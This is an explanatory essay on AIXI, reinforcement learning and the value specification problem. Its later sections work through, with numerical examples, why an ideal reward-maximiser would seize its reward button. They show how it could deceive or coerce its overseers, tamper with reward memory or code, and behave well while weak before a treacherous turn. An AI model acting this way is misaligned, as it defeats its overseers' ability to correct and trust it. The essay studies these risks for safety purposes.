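# AIXI and the reward button: what an ideal reinforcement learner shows about specifying values

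## Reward, utility and the problem of specifying values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. The designers arrange for the reward to go up when things go well, instead of listing the right moves, and the program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Engineers use the method to train robots and game-playing programs. Theorists have also asked what a perfect learner of this kind would do, and the best-known answer is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner.

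The method also seems to get around the old problem that people cannot write down everything they value. They can usually tell when they approve of something, and a designer can turn that approval into reward. It is harder to say whether a very capable learner would then pick up the values behind the approval, and stating that question properly requires a few definitions.

### The loop of action and reward

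A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent acts and the environment sends back an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward, which is always a single number. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes AIXI's situation in these terms, where each action can depend on all earlier actions, observations and rewards.

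A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the general setting of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent keeps an internal state, updates it with each new observation, and applies the policy to it to choose the next action. Many treatments simplify this by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state of the environment. That assumption suits a chess program, which receives the entire board position, better than a robot with one camera.

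The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A policy might be "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

The agent's aim is to maximise total reward over time, and this total is the return. The next reward alone is a poor guide, since a robot that searches on a low battery may gain one can and then need rescuing. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the agent counts. Many designs also discount, which means that they multiply each later reward by a further factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

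return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The robot's choice can depend on how it counts future rewards, even when the office and the rewards stay the same. Suppose it must choose between two corridors. The near one yields 5 cans on the next step and nothing on the two after that. The far one yields nothing for two steps and then 10 cans. If the robot counts three steps without discounting, the returns are 5 and 10, and it takes the far corridor. If it counts only two steps, the returns are 5 and 0, and it takes the near one. With three steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the far corridor is worth 10 × 0.81 = 8.1, so the robot still takes it. With γ = 0.5, the far corridor is worth only 2.5, so the robot takes the near one.

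Discounting also makes endless streams of reward easier to compare. Without it, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite return, which is awkward to compare with other infinite returns. With discounting, the same stream is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore prefers an endless run of single cans to a one-off haul of 90.

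Whoever sets up the problem decides where to draw the line between agent and environment, and it seldom matches the machine's physical boundary. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts a robot's motors and sensors in the environment, on the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent. The reward calculation always counts as outside too, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because it defines the task. This mathematical convention doesn't protect the hardware, because sensors, cables and buttons are part of the environment that the agent's actions affect.

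### Wishes, signals and utility functions

The people who built the can-collecting robot presumably want a tidy office, with the empties recycled and unfinished drinks left alone. They send the robot a reward signal of 1 whenever a sensor in its bin registers a can. A utility function, which is easy to confuse with both the designers' goal and the reward signal, assigns a value to whole histories or states of the world. It need not refer to reward, and could for example be the number of cans that end up recycled.

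When the robot works normally, the designers' wish, the reward signal and the utility function are all increasingly satisfied together, which is why people confuse them. If the bin sensor sticks and registers a can at every step, the return rises but the number of cans recycled does not. If the robot takes full cans off people's desks, the reward and the number of cans recycled both rise, but the designers are unhappy. A utility function can therefore be about the world, as it should be, and still fail to capture what the designers want.

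Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish the intended reward R*(s), which depends on the true state s of the world, from the implemented reward R̃(o), which depends only on the observation o. The agent optimises R̃ and never sees R*. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, similarly distinguishes goals that a designer specifies in terms of outcomes from rewards specified in terms of observations.

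Much of reinforcement learning relies on the hope that a well-chosen signal makes the distinction between reward and utility harmless. The textbook chapter calls this the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Whoever chooses that number must then make sure it reflects the intended goal. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them while losing the game.

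The same chapter poses a puzzle in which a robot in a maze earns a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, the robot is no better at escaping. The designer wanted it to escape quickly, but the return is exactly 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze fixes this by giving faster escapes a higher return.

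### The value specification problem

With a maze, the designer can see what the specification is missing and add it. The value specification problem is how to get an agent to pursue what its designers want when they cannot write it down in full. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) traces the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to his book on advanced AI, summarises it as how to cause an AI to pursue your goals.

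A chess player's preferences are easy to specify. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, writes them in one line, assigning 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. Happiness is much harder to specify. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer trying to make a machine promote it. The programmer needs a utility function that scores possible worlds by how much happiness they contain, but no programming language has a term for happiness. Defining it with other human words, such as enjoyment or fulfilment, doesn't solve the problem, because those words need definitions too. The definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

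A rough stand-in might seem good enough. Soares's case against that starts from a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard: train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a powerful one that acts to bring about as many of them as possible. Soares argues that the powerful system would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Until now nearly everything human-shaped that looked happy has been a person about two metres tall, so a count of happy-looking things has been a fair proxy for happy people. The count contains nothing about size or moral worth, though, and the way to push it as high as possible is to make the figures small and empty. (Hibbard has since accepted the criticism.)

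Patching the rule doesn't help much, because each patch blocks one route to a higher score and the agent keeps searching for others. If the rule requires real humans, the agent may score highest by drugging them. If the rule also forbids drugs, the agent may score highest by directly manipulating the brain's pleasure centres.

These thought experiments concern machines far more capable than any that existed when Soares wrote, but the same pattern appears in simpler systems. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell, published in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by trial and selection) had to produce an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines, which nobody had thought to rule out. How hard the problem is for values remains disputed. Everitt and colleagues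 cite both a published criticism and a published defence of Bostrom's argument that it is hard.

A sufficiently intelligent machine would probably know what its designers meant, but Soares argues that knowing is not enough. He compares the machine to humans, who have worked out that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet go on using contraceptives without any sense of having missed the point. Similarly, an agent could have an excellent model of its designers' intentions and no tendency to act on them, unless something in its construction makes it do so.

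The remaining option is to specify values indirectly. Soares observes that nobody can write a formal rule for spotting a cat in a video, but engineers can train a recogniser on examples. Perhaps values could be learned the same way. The designers would only have to judge what they see, and a capable learner would work out the rest. In one widely used method, which Van Roy describes, engineers show people two stretches of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to their choices. The simplest version of the indirect approach is a reward button, which the programmers press whenever the agent does something they like.

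### Wireheading and reward hacking

The first animal trained with something like a reward button was probably a rat. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was studying electrical stimulation deep in the brain. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, describes how Olds put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open box and used a hand-held button to give it brief shocks. The rat kept returning to where it had last received one. The electrode had missed its target and landed in a nerve pathway where stimulation worked as a reward. Olds could soon direct the rat to almost any spot in the box by stimulating it after each step in the right direction.

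In a later test, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food entered a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and a shock available halfway down the right one. It learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there, never reaching the mash. Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

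The experimenters also gave the rats a pedal to stimulate themselves with. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that one rat pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. With the electrode at another site, rates reached 7,000 an hour. Rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain, however, slowed down when they had the pedal all day. While the experimenter held the button, the rat learned to go where the experimenter wanted, but once it had the pedal, it learned to press that instead.

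The word "wirehead" came later, from Larry Niven's science fiction stories, beginning in 1969, where it means a person addicted to current from such an implant. AI researchers now use "wireheading" to mean raising the reward signal by interfering with how it is produced or delivered, without achieving what the signal was meant to indicate.

Reward hacking is the broader term for any way of scoring high reward that defeats the designers' purpose. Most of it involves no tampering. Van Roy gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between clips of play, then trained an agent on it. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People had favoured clips that showed progress towards the key, but the fitting procedure wrongly attributed that progress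 to the ladder itself, so the agent earned high reward there without tampering.

Africa and Ting provide a small modern example of wireheading. They trained language models to write one-sentence summaries of news stories and grade their own work, using the grade as the reward. In one model the reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries, by an outside measure, was near 0.05. When the outside measure supplied the reward, both figures were around 0.20. Some of the gap was overconfidence, because models whose self-grades didn't affect their reward also overrated themselves, by about 0.55 compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The model also didn't have to take control of the signal, because the researchers had handed it over, much as Olds handed over the pedal.

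Reward hacking and wireheading are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Africa and Ting list as reward hacking a robot gripper that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to have grasped it. This could also be described as interfering with the measurement, as in wireheading. They keep the terms separate because the remedies differ. A badly chosen reward can be replaced with a better one, but even a well-chosen reward is vulnerable to wireheading unless the system is designed so that the agent cannot gain control of the signal.

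Suppose programmers reward an agent as capable as AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something they approve of. Would the agent come to pursue what they value, or would it get more reward by taking control of the button?

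## How AIXI is defined and how it chooses

AIXI's response to a reward button depends on how it picks its actions, which Hutter's definition specifies exactly. The definition, first published in 2000, combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, gives the probability of each possible next item in a sequence of data. Sequential decision theory gives the best plan for an agent that already knows the probabilities.

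*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts with an agent that knows its environment completely and acts for a fixed number of steps. Such an agent has only finitely many ways to behave, so it can go through them all and pick the one with the highest total reward. If the environment involves chance and the agent knows the odds, it picks the behaviour with the highest average total reward. In the hard case, the agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment, and Hutter takes the missing odds from Solomonoff.

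### Predicting from programs

Most people would expect the digits 0101010101 to be followed by a 0. But the rule "alternate for ten digits, then print 1 forever" fits those digits as well as "alternate forever" does, and it predicts a 1. Solomonoff's method keeps every computer program whose output starts with the digits seen so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the program that alternates forever takes 10 bits and the one that switches to 1s takes 20, the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be about 99.9%.

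The weights correspond to a thought experiment with a coin. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it bits chosen by coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular 10-bit program is 2^−10. Adding up the weights of all the programs whose output starts with a given string gives the chance that the machine's output starts that way. This assignment of weights is the universal prior. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. (Some programs stop printing, so the predictions can add up to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of death, a reading that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine.)

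Learning then consists of eliminating programs. When a new digit arrives, every program that printed a different digit drops out. The rest keep their relative weights, scaled up to total 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, in the simple case where each hypothesis makes definite predictions. Random processes need no separate treatment, because each is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

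Hutter also gives a bound on the predictor's total squared error. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The predictor's error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the digit that actually came. The sum of the squared errors over all time is at most ½ ln 2 × K, or about 0.35 K. For a sequence whose shortest program is 100 bits long, that is less than 35. Each time the predictor gives the correct digit less than an even chance, the sum grows by more than 0.25, so for that sequence this can happen at most 138 times, even if the sequence is endless. The digits of π look random, but a short program prints them, so the predictor soon gets nearly all of them right.

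### From prediction to action

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what it sees next, so Hutter has each program take the agent's actions as input and print an observation and a reward after each action. Each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment. For the can-collecting robot, one program might simulate an office with corridors, cans and a draining battery. The weights stay at 2^−ℓ, and programs still drop out when they contradict the history.

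The agent also has to plan, which it does by working backwards from the last step. For each history that could lead up to that step, it finds the action with the highest average reward. Knowing what it would do there, it can value the actions at the step before, and so on back to the present. The calculation alternates between taking a maximum over the agent's own actions and taking an average over the inputs that might follow. This accounts for the agent's ability to change course after seeing the result of an action. Comparing the average total rewards of fixed lists of future actions would ignore that ability, and so undervalue actions that give the agent useful information. Chess programs search in a similar way, but they assume the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, while AIXI averages over the possible replies.

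### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. Here the parentheses after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | The present step, and the last step of the agent's life |
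| aₖ | The action at step k |
| oₖ, rₖ | The observation and the reward that follow it |
| arg max | The action that makes everything to its right as large as possible |
| max | The largest value that any available action gives |
| Σ | A sum over all the items in the parentheses |
| U | The universal Turing machine |
| q | A program that could be generating the agent's inputs |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | The condition that q, run on U with these actions, prints exactly these observations and rewards |
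| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would print one particular history from the first step to step m. Everything before step k has already happened, so the sum excludes programs that contradict it, and this is the only way AIXI learns. The square brackets hold the total reward over the rest of that history. AIXI plans through the alternating maxima and sums to the left, and "arg max" returns the action to take now. The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total would not change which action is chosen.

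### An example with two programs

Suppose AIXI controls the can-collecting robot and the choice is again between two corridors. In reality infinitely many programs fit any history, but imagine that only two are left, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−12, a ratio of four to one, so after scaling they are 0.8 and 0.2. They predict these rewards for each trip down a corridor:

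| | Left corridor | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10-bit program (0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| 12-bit program (0.2) | 0 | 6 |

With one step remaining, the left corridor is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 and the right corridor is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, so the robot goes left.

With two steps left, the robot can use the result of the first trip to choose the second. Suppose it goes left first. If the 10-bit program is correct, the robot collects 5, learns this and collects another 5. If the 12-bit program is correct, it collects nothing, switches to the right corridor and collects 6. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Going right first averages 0.8 × (1 + 5) + 0.2 × (6 + 6) = 7.2, so the robot again goes left.

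Suppose the robot finds the left corridor empty and the reward is 0. The 10-bit program predicted 5, so it drops out, however well it had predicted before. The weight of the 12-bit program rises from 0.2 to 1. The left corridor is now worth 0 and the right one 6, so the robot turns right.

The best plan that ignores the result of the first trip is to go left twice, which is worth only 8. The other 1.2 comes from being able to change course, and the formula includes it because the second maximum comes after the first average.

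A small change to the example makes the robot explore. Suppose the 12-bit program also predicts an open stairwell in the left corridor. If the program is correct, a robot that goes left falls in and never earns anything again. With two steps remaining, going left is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and going right first is still worth 7.2, so the robot goes left despite the risk. With ten steps remaining, going left is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40. Going right first is worth 0.8 × (1 + 45) + 0.2 × 60 = 48.8, since one trip to the right shows whether the left is safe. The robot now gives up four probable cans to find out, even though it has no separate rule for curiosity or caution.

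### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other agent has a higher expected total reward when the universal prior supplies the probabilities. This follows almost directly from the definition, because AIXI picks the actions that maximise that quantity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that AIXI earns the most reward on a weighted average over all environments, but not in every individual environment.

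No agent could do best in every environment, as Hutter's 2007 heaven and hell example shows. The agent's first action is either 0 or 1. In one environment, 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and 0 leads to no reward ever. In a second environment, the consequences are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in does perfectly, but one that doesn't know can't find out before choosing, and either choice leads to no reward ever in one of the two environments. Prediction doesn't have this problem, because a wrong guess about the next digit doesn't change the digits that follow.

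Hutter looked for weaker guarantees that an agent could meet. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes, in any computable environment. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In 2007, Hutter said he expected AIXI to be universally optimal in a stronger sense, but that this still needed a proof.

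Bayes-optimality also links AIXI to a proposed measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter suggested defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To score an agent, take its expected reward in each computable environment, multiply it by the environment's weight under the universal prior, and add up the results:

intelligence of an agent = Σ(all environments) weight of the environment × expected reward there

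The score gives more weight to simple environments than to complicated ones. If rewards are scaled suitably, it lies between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score because the score is the quantity it maximises. An agent built to minimise that quantity would get the lowest score, although it would need to understand its environments just as well.

Genewein and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, use the measure to think about how far AI could progress. Their scale runs from artificial general intelligence, which they place at about the level of a median human, through superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything, to AIXI. Extrapolating from current systems gives one view of what superintelligence might be like, and AIXI gives another by setting an upper limit.

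They also explain that, because AIXI is a method of learning, it should be compared with a way of training a language model. A fair comparison with a finished model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialised system could beat AIXI on a narrow set of tests, and AIXI's advantage is only certain once the tests are broad enough. The group grants that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

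### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine it runs on, just as the same task can take ten lines in one programming language and a hundred in another. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first loads a translator. Changing machines therefore changes K by at most the length of the translator, and a badly chosen machine causes only a limited number of extra prediction errors. In 2007 Hutter expected the choice to have only a slight effect on AIXI as well.

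The choice of universal machine can greatly affect how AIXI behaves. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and build a prior that makes AIXI follow it. They imagine an environment that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent first departs from it. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight in the prior.

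Suppose the punishing environment has ten times the weight of all the others combined, so the scaled weights are about 0.91 and 0.09, and suppose the expected total reward always lies between 0 and 1. Departing from the policy earns nothing if the punishing environment is real and at most 1 otherwise, so on average it earns at most about 0.09. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.1. While it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see without the threat, so no observation lowers the punishing environment's weight. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so an agent that uses it counts as AIXI.

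A second construction is for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. It uses a universal Turing machine on which the first m bits of every program scramble the agent's actions, flipping some and leaving others unchanged. All scramblings have equal weight, so every action has the same expected result and any behaviour counts as optimal.

These results also undermine AIXI's optimality guarantees. Leike and Hutter prove that some choices of machine bring AIXI's intelligence, as measured with the original machine, arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Changing the machine used for the measurement can also bring the score for "do nothing" arbitrarily close to the highest. Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it. For any policy, some computable environments reward exactly that policy and punish all others, so no other policy can match it everywhere. AIXI is still Bayes-optimal,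 but only relative to a prior that somebody has to choose.

How much this matters depends on how natural we require the machine to be. The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the scrambling one unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. But nobody has found an accepted test that rules such machines out. Predictions about what AIXI would do, including with a reward button, therefore assume a machine without built-in dogmas of this kind.

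Part of the trouble is that AIXI stops exploring once it estimates that exploring is no longer worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes extra exploration as a way to ease the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. A dogmatic agent would then occasionally test its beliefs. This agent is no longer AIXI, though, and the tests could be dangerous in a world with real hazards, such as stairwells.

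### What a computer could run

No computer can run AIXI. The formula refers to all programs that print a given history, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print again. But Hutter (2012) describes AIXI as limit-computable, which means a computer could produce a series of guesses that would eventually settle on the right action, although nobody would know when it had settled.

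Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that this claim is too strong for the usual version with discounting and an infinite horizon. One obstacle is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, either would do, but successive estimates may keep changing which one is ahead, and detecting a tie is very hard. The other is that Hutter's 2005 book defines value over an infinite horizon by counting only futures in which the environment never stops responding.

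Leike and Hutter remedy both problems by using a different definition of value and settling for an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin, ε, of the best possible. That agent is limit-computable. With the finite lifetime in the one-line formula, AIXI is not computable, but their results don't establish whether the exact version is limit-computable.

Hutter deliberately left computing time out of AIXI's definition, so the theory measures how much experience an agent needs but not how much computation. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. AIXI could learn to decrypt such messages after very few steps of interaction, because a short program describes how to do it. The program would take an enormous time to run, but this does not affect its weight.

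Hutter's AIXItl is a version that a computer could run in principle. It limits programs to l bits and to t units of computing time per step. Instead of searching through possible environments, it searches through possible agents, as follows:

1. Go through all possible proofs up to a fixed length and keep those showing that some agent program never overestimates its own future reward.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
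3. At each step, run the remaining programs for time t. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proofs matter because otherwise a program could be chosen every time by printing a very high estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof, when they are compared by their justified estimates. This guarantee doesn't cover excellent programs whose estimates are too hard to prove. Each step takes time proportional to t × 2^l, so even a limit of 100 bits, far too short for any interesting program, would multiply the running time by about 10^30. The initial search through proofs typically takes even longer. A more modest approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a restricted set of models and samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. Hutter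 reports that it learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) describes AIQI, a relative of AIXI that does not model the environment. AIXI predicts what will happen and then plans, while AIQI uses its history to predict, for each available action, the total reward it will receive over a fixed number of steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally picks one at random. Much practical reinforcement learning works this way. As in AIXI, the predictor is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, but the hypotheses are about the agent's own future rewards.

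Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, provided its hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards it will receive. An earlier theorem rules out such a guarantee, for margins below a quarter, for every agent that never acts at random, including AIXI. The condition on AIQI is circular, because the pattern of rewards depends on how AIQI behaves, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee show that the condition can be met using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, so AIQI in its full form is, like AIXI, an ideal. Their result also shows that an agent can approach optimal reward-seeking without first working out how its world produces the reward.

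### What the designer still has to supply

The formula leaves the agent's lifetime m open, and the choice can greatly change how the agent behaves. Hutter imagines an agent that earns nothing while it works, but after s days of work in a row can take s² days off, with a reward of 1 for each day off. If it has 110 days to live, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would earn only about 73. An agent with an infinite lifetime can always get a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and never earns anything. Discounting future rewards avoids this problem, but the designer then has to choose how steeply to discount.

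The formula also doesn't specify where the reward comes from. The number r is part of what a program prints, along with the observation. For a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI, Hutter suggests combining battery charge, the condition of the robot's body, and reward and punishment from teachers. In a 2007 article, he expected people to eventually use reward to tell such agents what is good and what is wrong. The article also warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward by manipulating or threatening its teachers.

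AIXI maximises a reward signal that comes from outside the agent. Its formula includes the reward but not the battery, sensor or person that produces it, so the mathematics is the same whatever the source. Wyeth and Hutter have since extended the definition to agents with other utility functions.

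## The reward button argument, premise by premise

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the reward button through a problem about delegation. Someone wants to build a helper more intelligent than they are and have it pursue their goals. The builder holds all the power until they switch the helper on, because they decide exactly what to build, but then the helper has the advantage because it is much more intelligent. If the helper is AIXI, the builder hopes that rewarding it with a button will get it to use its intelligence to work out what the goals are.

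### Why the button is attractive

As Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out, designers with a reward button only have to give reward in proportion to how satisfied they are.

AIXI also looks ideal for learning what people want. Suppose it controls the can-collecting robot, and the programmers want the empties cleared and unfinished drinks left alone. On Monday the robot removes three empty cans and gets three presses of the reward button. This history fits both programs that predict a press for every can and programs that predict a press only for empty ones. On Tuesday the robot takes a half-full can from a desk and nobody presses the button, which rules out the programs that predicted a press for every can. After some months the remaining programs may predict that people dislike the robot making noise during meetings, even though nobody had thought to mention it. A better learner would need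 fewer presses to learn all this.

AIXI would probably become very good at predicting what the programmers approve of. But it uses its predictions to find the actions that bring the most reward, and a program that models the office well enough to predict button presses may also model the finger, the button and the cable. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI would use its intelligence to take control of the button, because that is a better way to maximise reward than working out what the person pressing it wants.

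Demski and Garrabrant connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. For most things a robot might do, a button press is a good sign of approval. They suggest two explanations for why it stops being one, and don't settle on either. The plans with the highest scores may be outliers in which the button is pressed without approval, or seizing the button may break the causal link that made a press a sign of approval. If outliers are the problem, experiments on weak agents could not reveal it, because a weak agent never searches far enough to find them.

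### The four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward.
2. It learns that presses of the button cause reward.
3. Some plan open to it secures presses without pleasing anyone.
4. That plan has a higher expected total reward than pleasing the programmers for the rest of the agent's life.

It follows that the agent will not please the programmers for the rest of its life, because it always takes the highest-valued plan and the plan in premise 3 has a higher value. It might not take that plan either, since another could be better, such as pleasing the programmers for a while and seizing the button later. The conclusion holds even if the agent neither resents nor misunderstands its programmers.

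Premise 1 is true of AIXI by definition, but whether it is true of trained systems is disputed. Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks. In everything AIXI has seen, pleasing people and getting button presses went together, so it would have to distinguish the two. The rest of the argument assumes that it does.

Premise 3 is about the agent's environment, and it is hard to deny for a capable agent in a real building. The agent could press the button itself or wedge something against it. It could also get the person to press the button, by deceiving them about what it has done or by frightening them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls the case where a human supplies the reward particularly worrying, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper also gives an example with no human in it, in which a game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that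 counts its score.

An agent could also tamper with the parts of the system between the button and itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that in a typical system, the computer stores each piece of human feedback in its memory, where the training procedure reads it. An agent that could write to that memory location wouldn't need the button. Many designers replace the person with a reward function, a program that takes in information about the world and outputs a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent may then have an incentive to alter the program's source code or output. If the designers keep updating the program from human feedback, the agent may also have an incentive to influence that feedback.

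That leaves premise 4, which depends on how much each plan pays and how likely it is to work.

### When seizing the button pays

Suppose a press gives a reward of 1. By honest work, the robot earns an average of 0.6 a step. To seize the button, it must spend two steps on the attempt, with no reward. The attempt then succeeds with probability p, after which the robot gets 1 at every remaining step. If it fails, the programmers lock the robot away and it gets 0 from then on. With n steps left, the two plans are worth:

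honest work = 0.6n

seizure = p(n − 2)

Seizure is the better plan when p is greater than 0.6n/(n − 2). The table compares the plans for a robot with a 90% chance of success, and gives the probability at which they would be equal.

| Steps left | Honest work | Seizure with p = 0.9 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | None: even certain success is worth less |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
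| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 88.2 | 0.61 |

A robot with a 90% chance of success does better by seizing the button only if it has more than 6 steps left. With 10 steps left, its chance of success, p, must be above 0.75, because the expected reward from seizing the button, 8p, has to exceed the 6 it would get from honest work. As the horizon gets longer, the two lost steps matter less and the break-even probability falls towards 0.6, the reward per step for honest work. Premise 4 can therefore be false for an agent with a short horizon or a poor chance of success, even if the other three premises are true.

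It would also be false for a robot that earned a reward of 1 at every step by honest work and was sure to go on doing so, because that robot could gain nothing by seizing the button. But the programmers can't easily arrange this. The robot can learn what they like from a press only if they sometimes withhold it, and a person with a button will get tired, go home or change their mind. The more discriminating the programmers are, the more reward a robot misses if it still makes mistakes.

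### Cooperation while weak

So far the robot has had only two options, to seize the button now or never. It could also work honestly for a while and try later, when its chances are better. Suppose it has 100 steps left and p is only 0.5 today, because the programmers watch it closely and it doesn't yet know the building. After ten steps of good behaviour, p will be 0.9. The robot's options are worth:

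- seize now: 0.5 × 98 = 49
- work honestly to the end: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- work honestly for ten steps, then seize: 0.6 × 10 + 0.9 × 88 = 85.2

The last plan is the best, so the robot starts by working honestly. It may do so even when seizing the button already beats a lifetime of honest work. With p at 0.9 and 100 steps left, seizing now is worth 88.2. Suppose one more step of good behaviour would raise p to 0.904. Waiting for that step and then seizing is worth 0.6 + 0.904 × 97, or about 88.3. The robot still receives reward while it waits, and a small increase in p applies to all later reward. An agent with a long life ahead of it can therefore do better by waiting a long time before seizing the button.

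During those steps, the programmers see a robot that clears empties and leaves drinks alone. A robot that would go on like this forever would behave the same way. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them, so the good behaviour can't help the programmers tell which robot they have. They may well take it as a reason to watch less closely, which raises p.

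Demski and Garrabrant describe a system that deceptively behaves as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. In the example, the robot's goal and rule stay the same throughout, but the rule leads to a different action once p is high enough.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares training an AI with rewards to training a bear cub with fish. The cub behaves well to get fish from its trainer, but the training can fail once the cub is a grown grizzly that understands its own strength. Similarly, an AI that had no chance to tamper with its reward during training might reason about the possibility later and come to see its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism. The paper raises the question of whether an AI could correctly infer that an action it has never tried would yield much more reward.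 AIXI, at least, would not need to try the action first. It values a plan by running its remaining programs forward, and a program that describes how the button works will predict a reward for any press, including one by the robot's own gripper.

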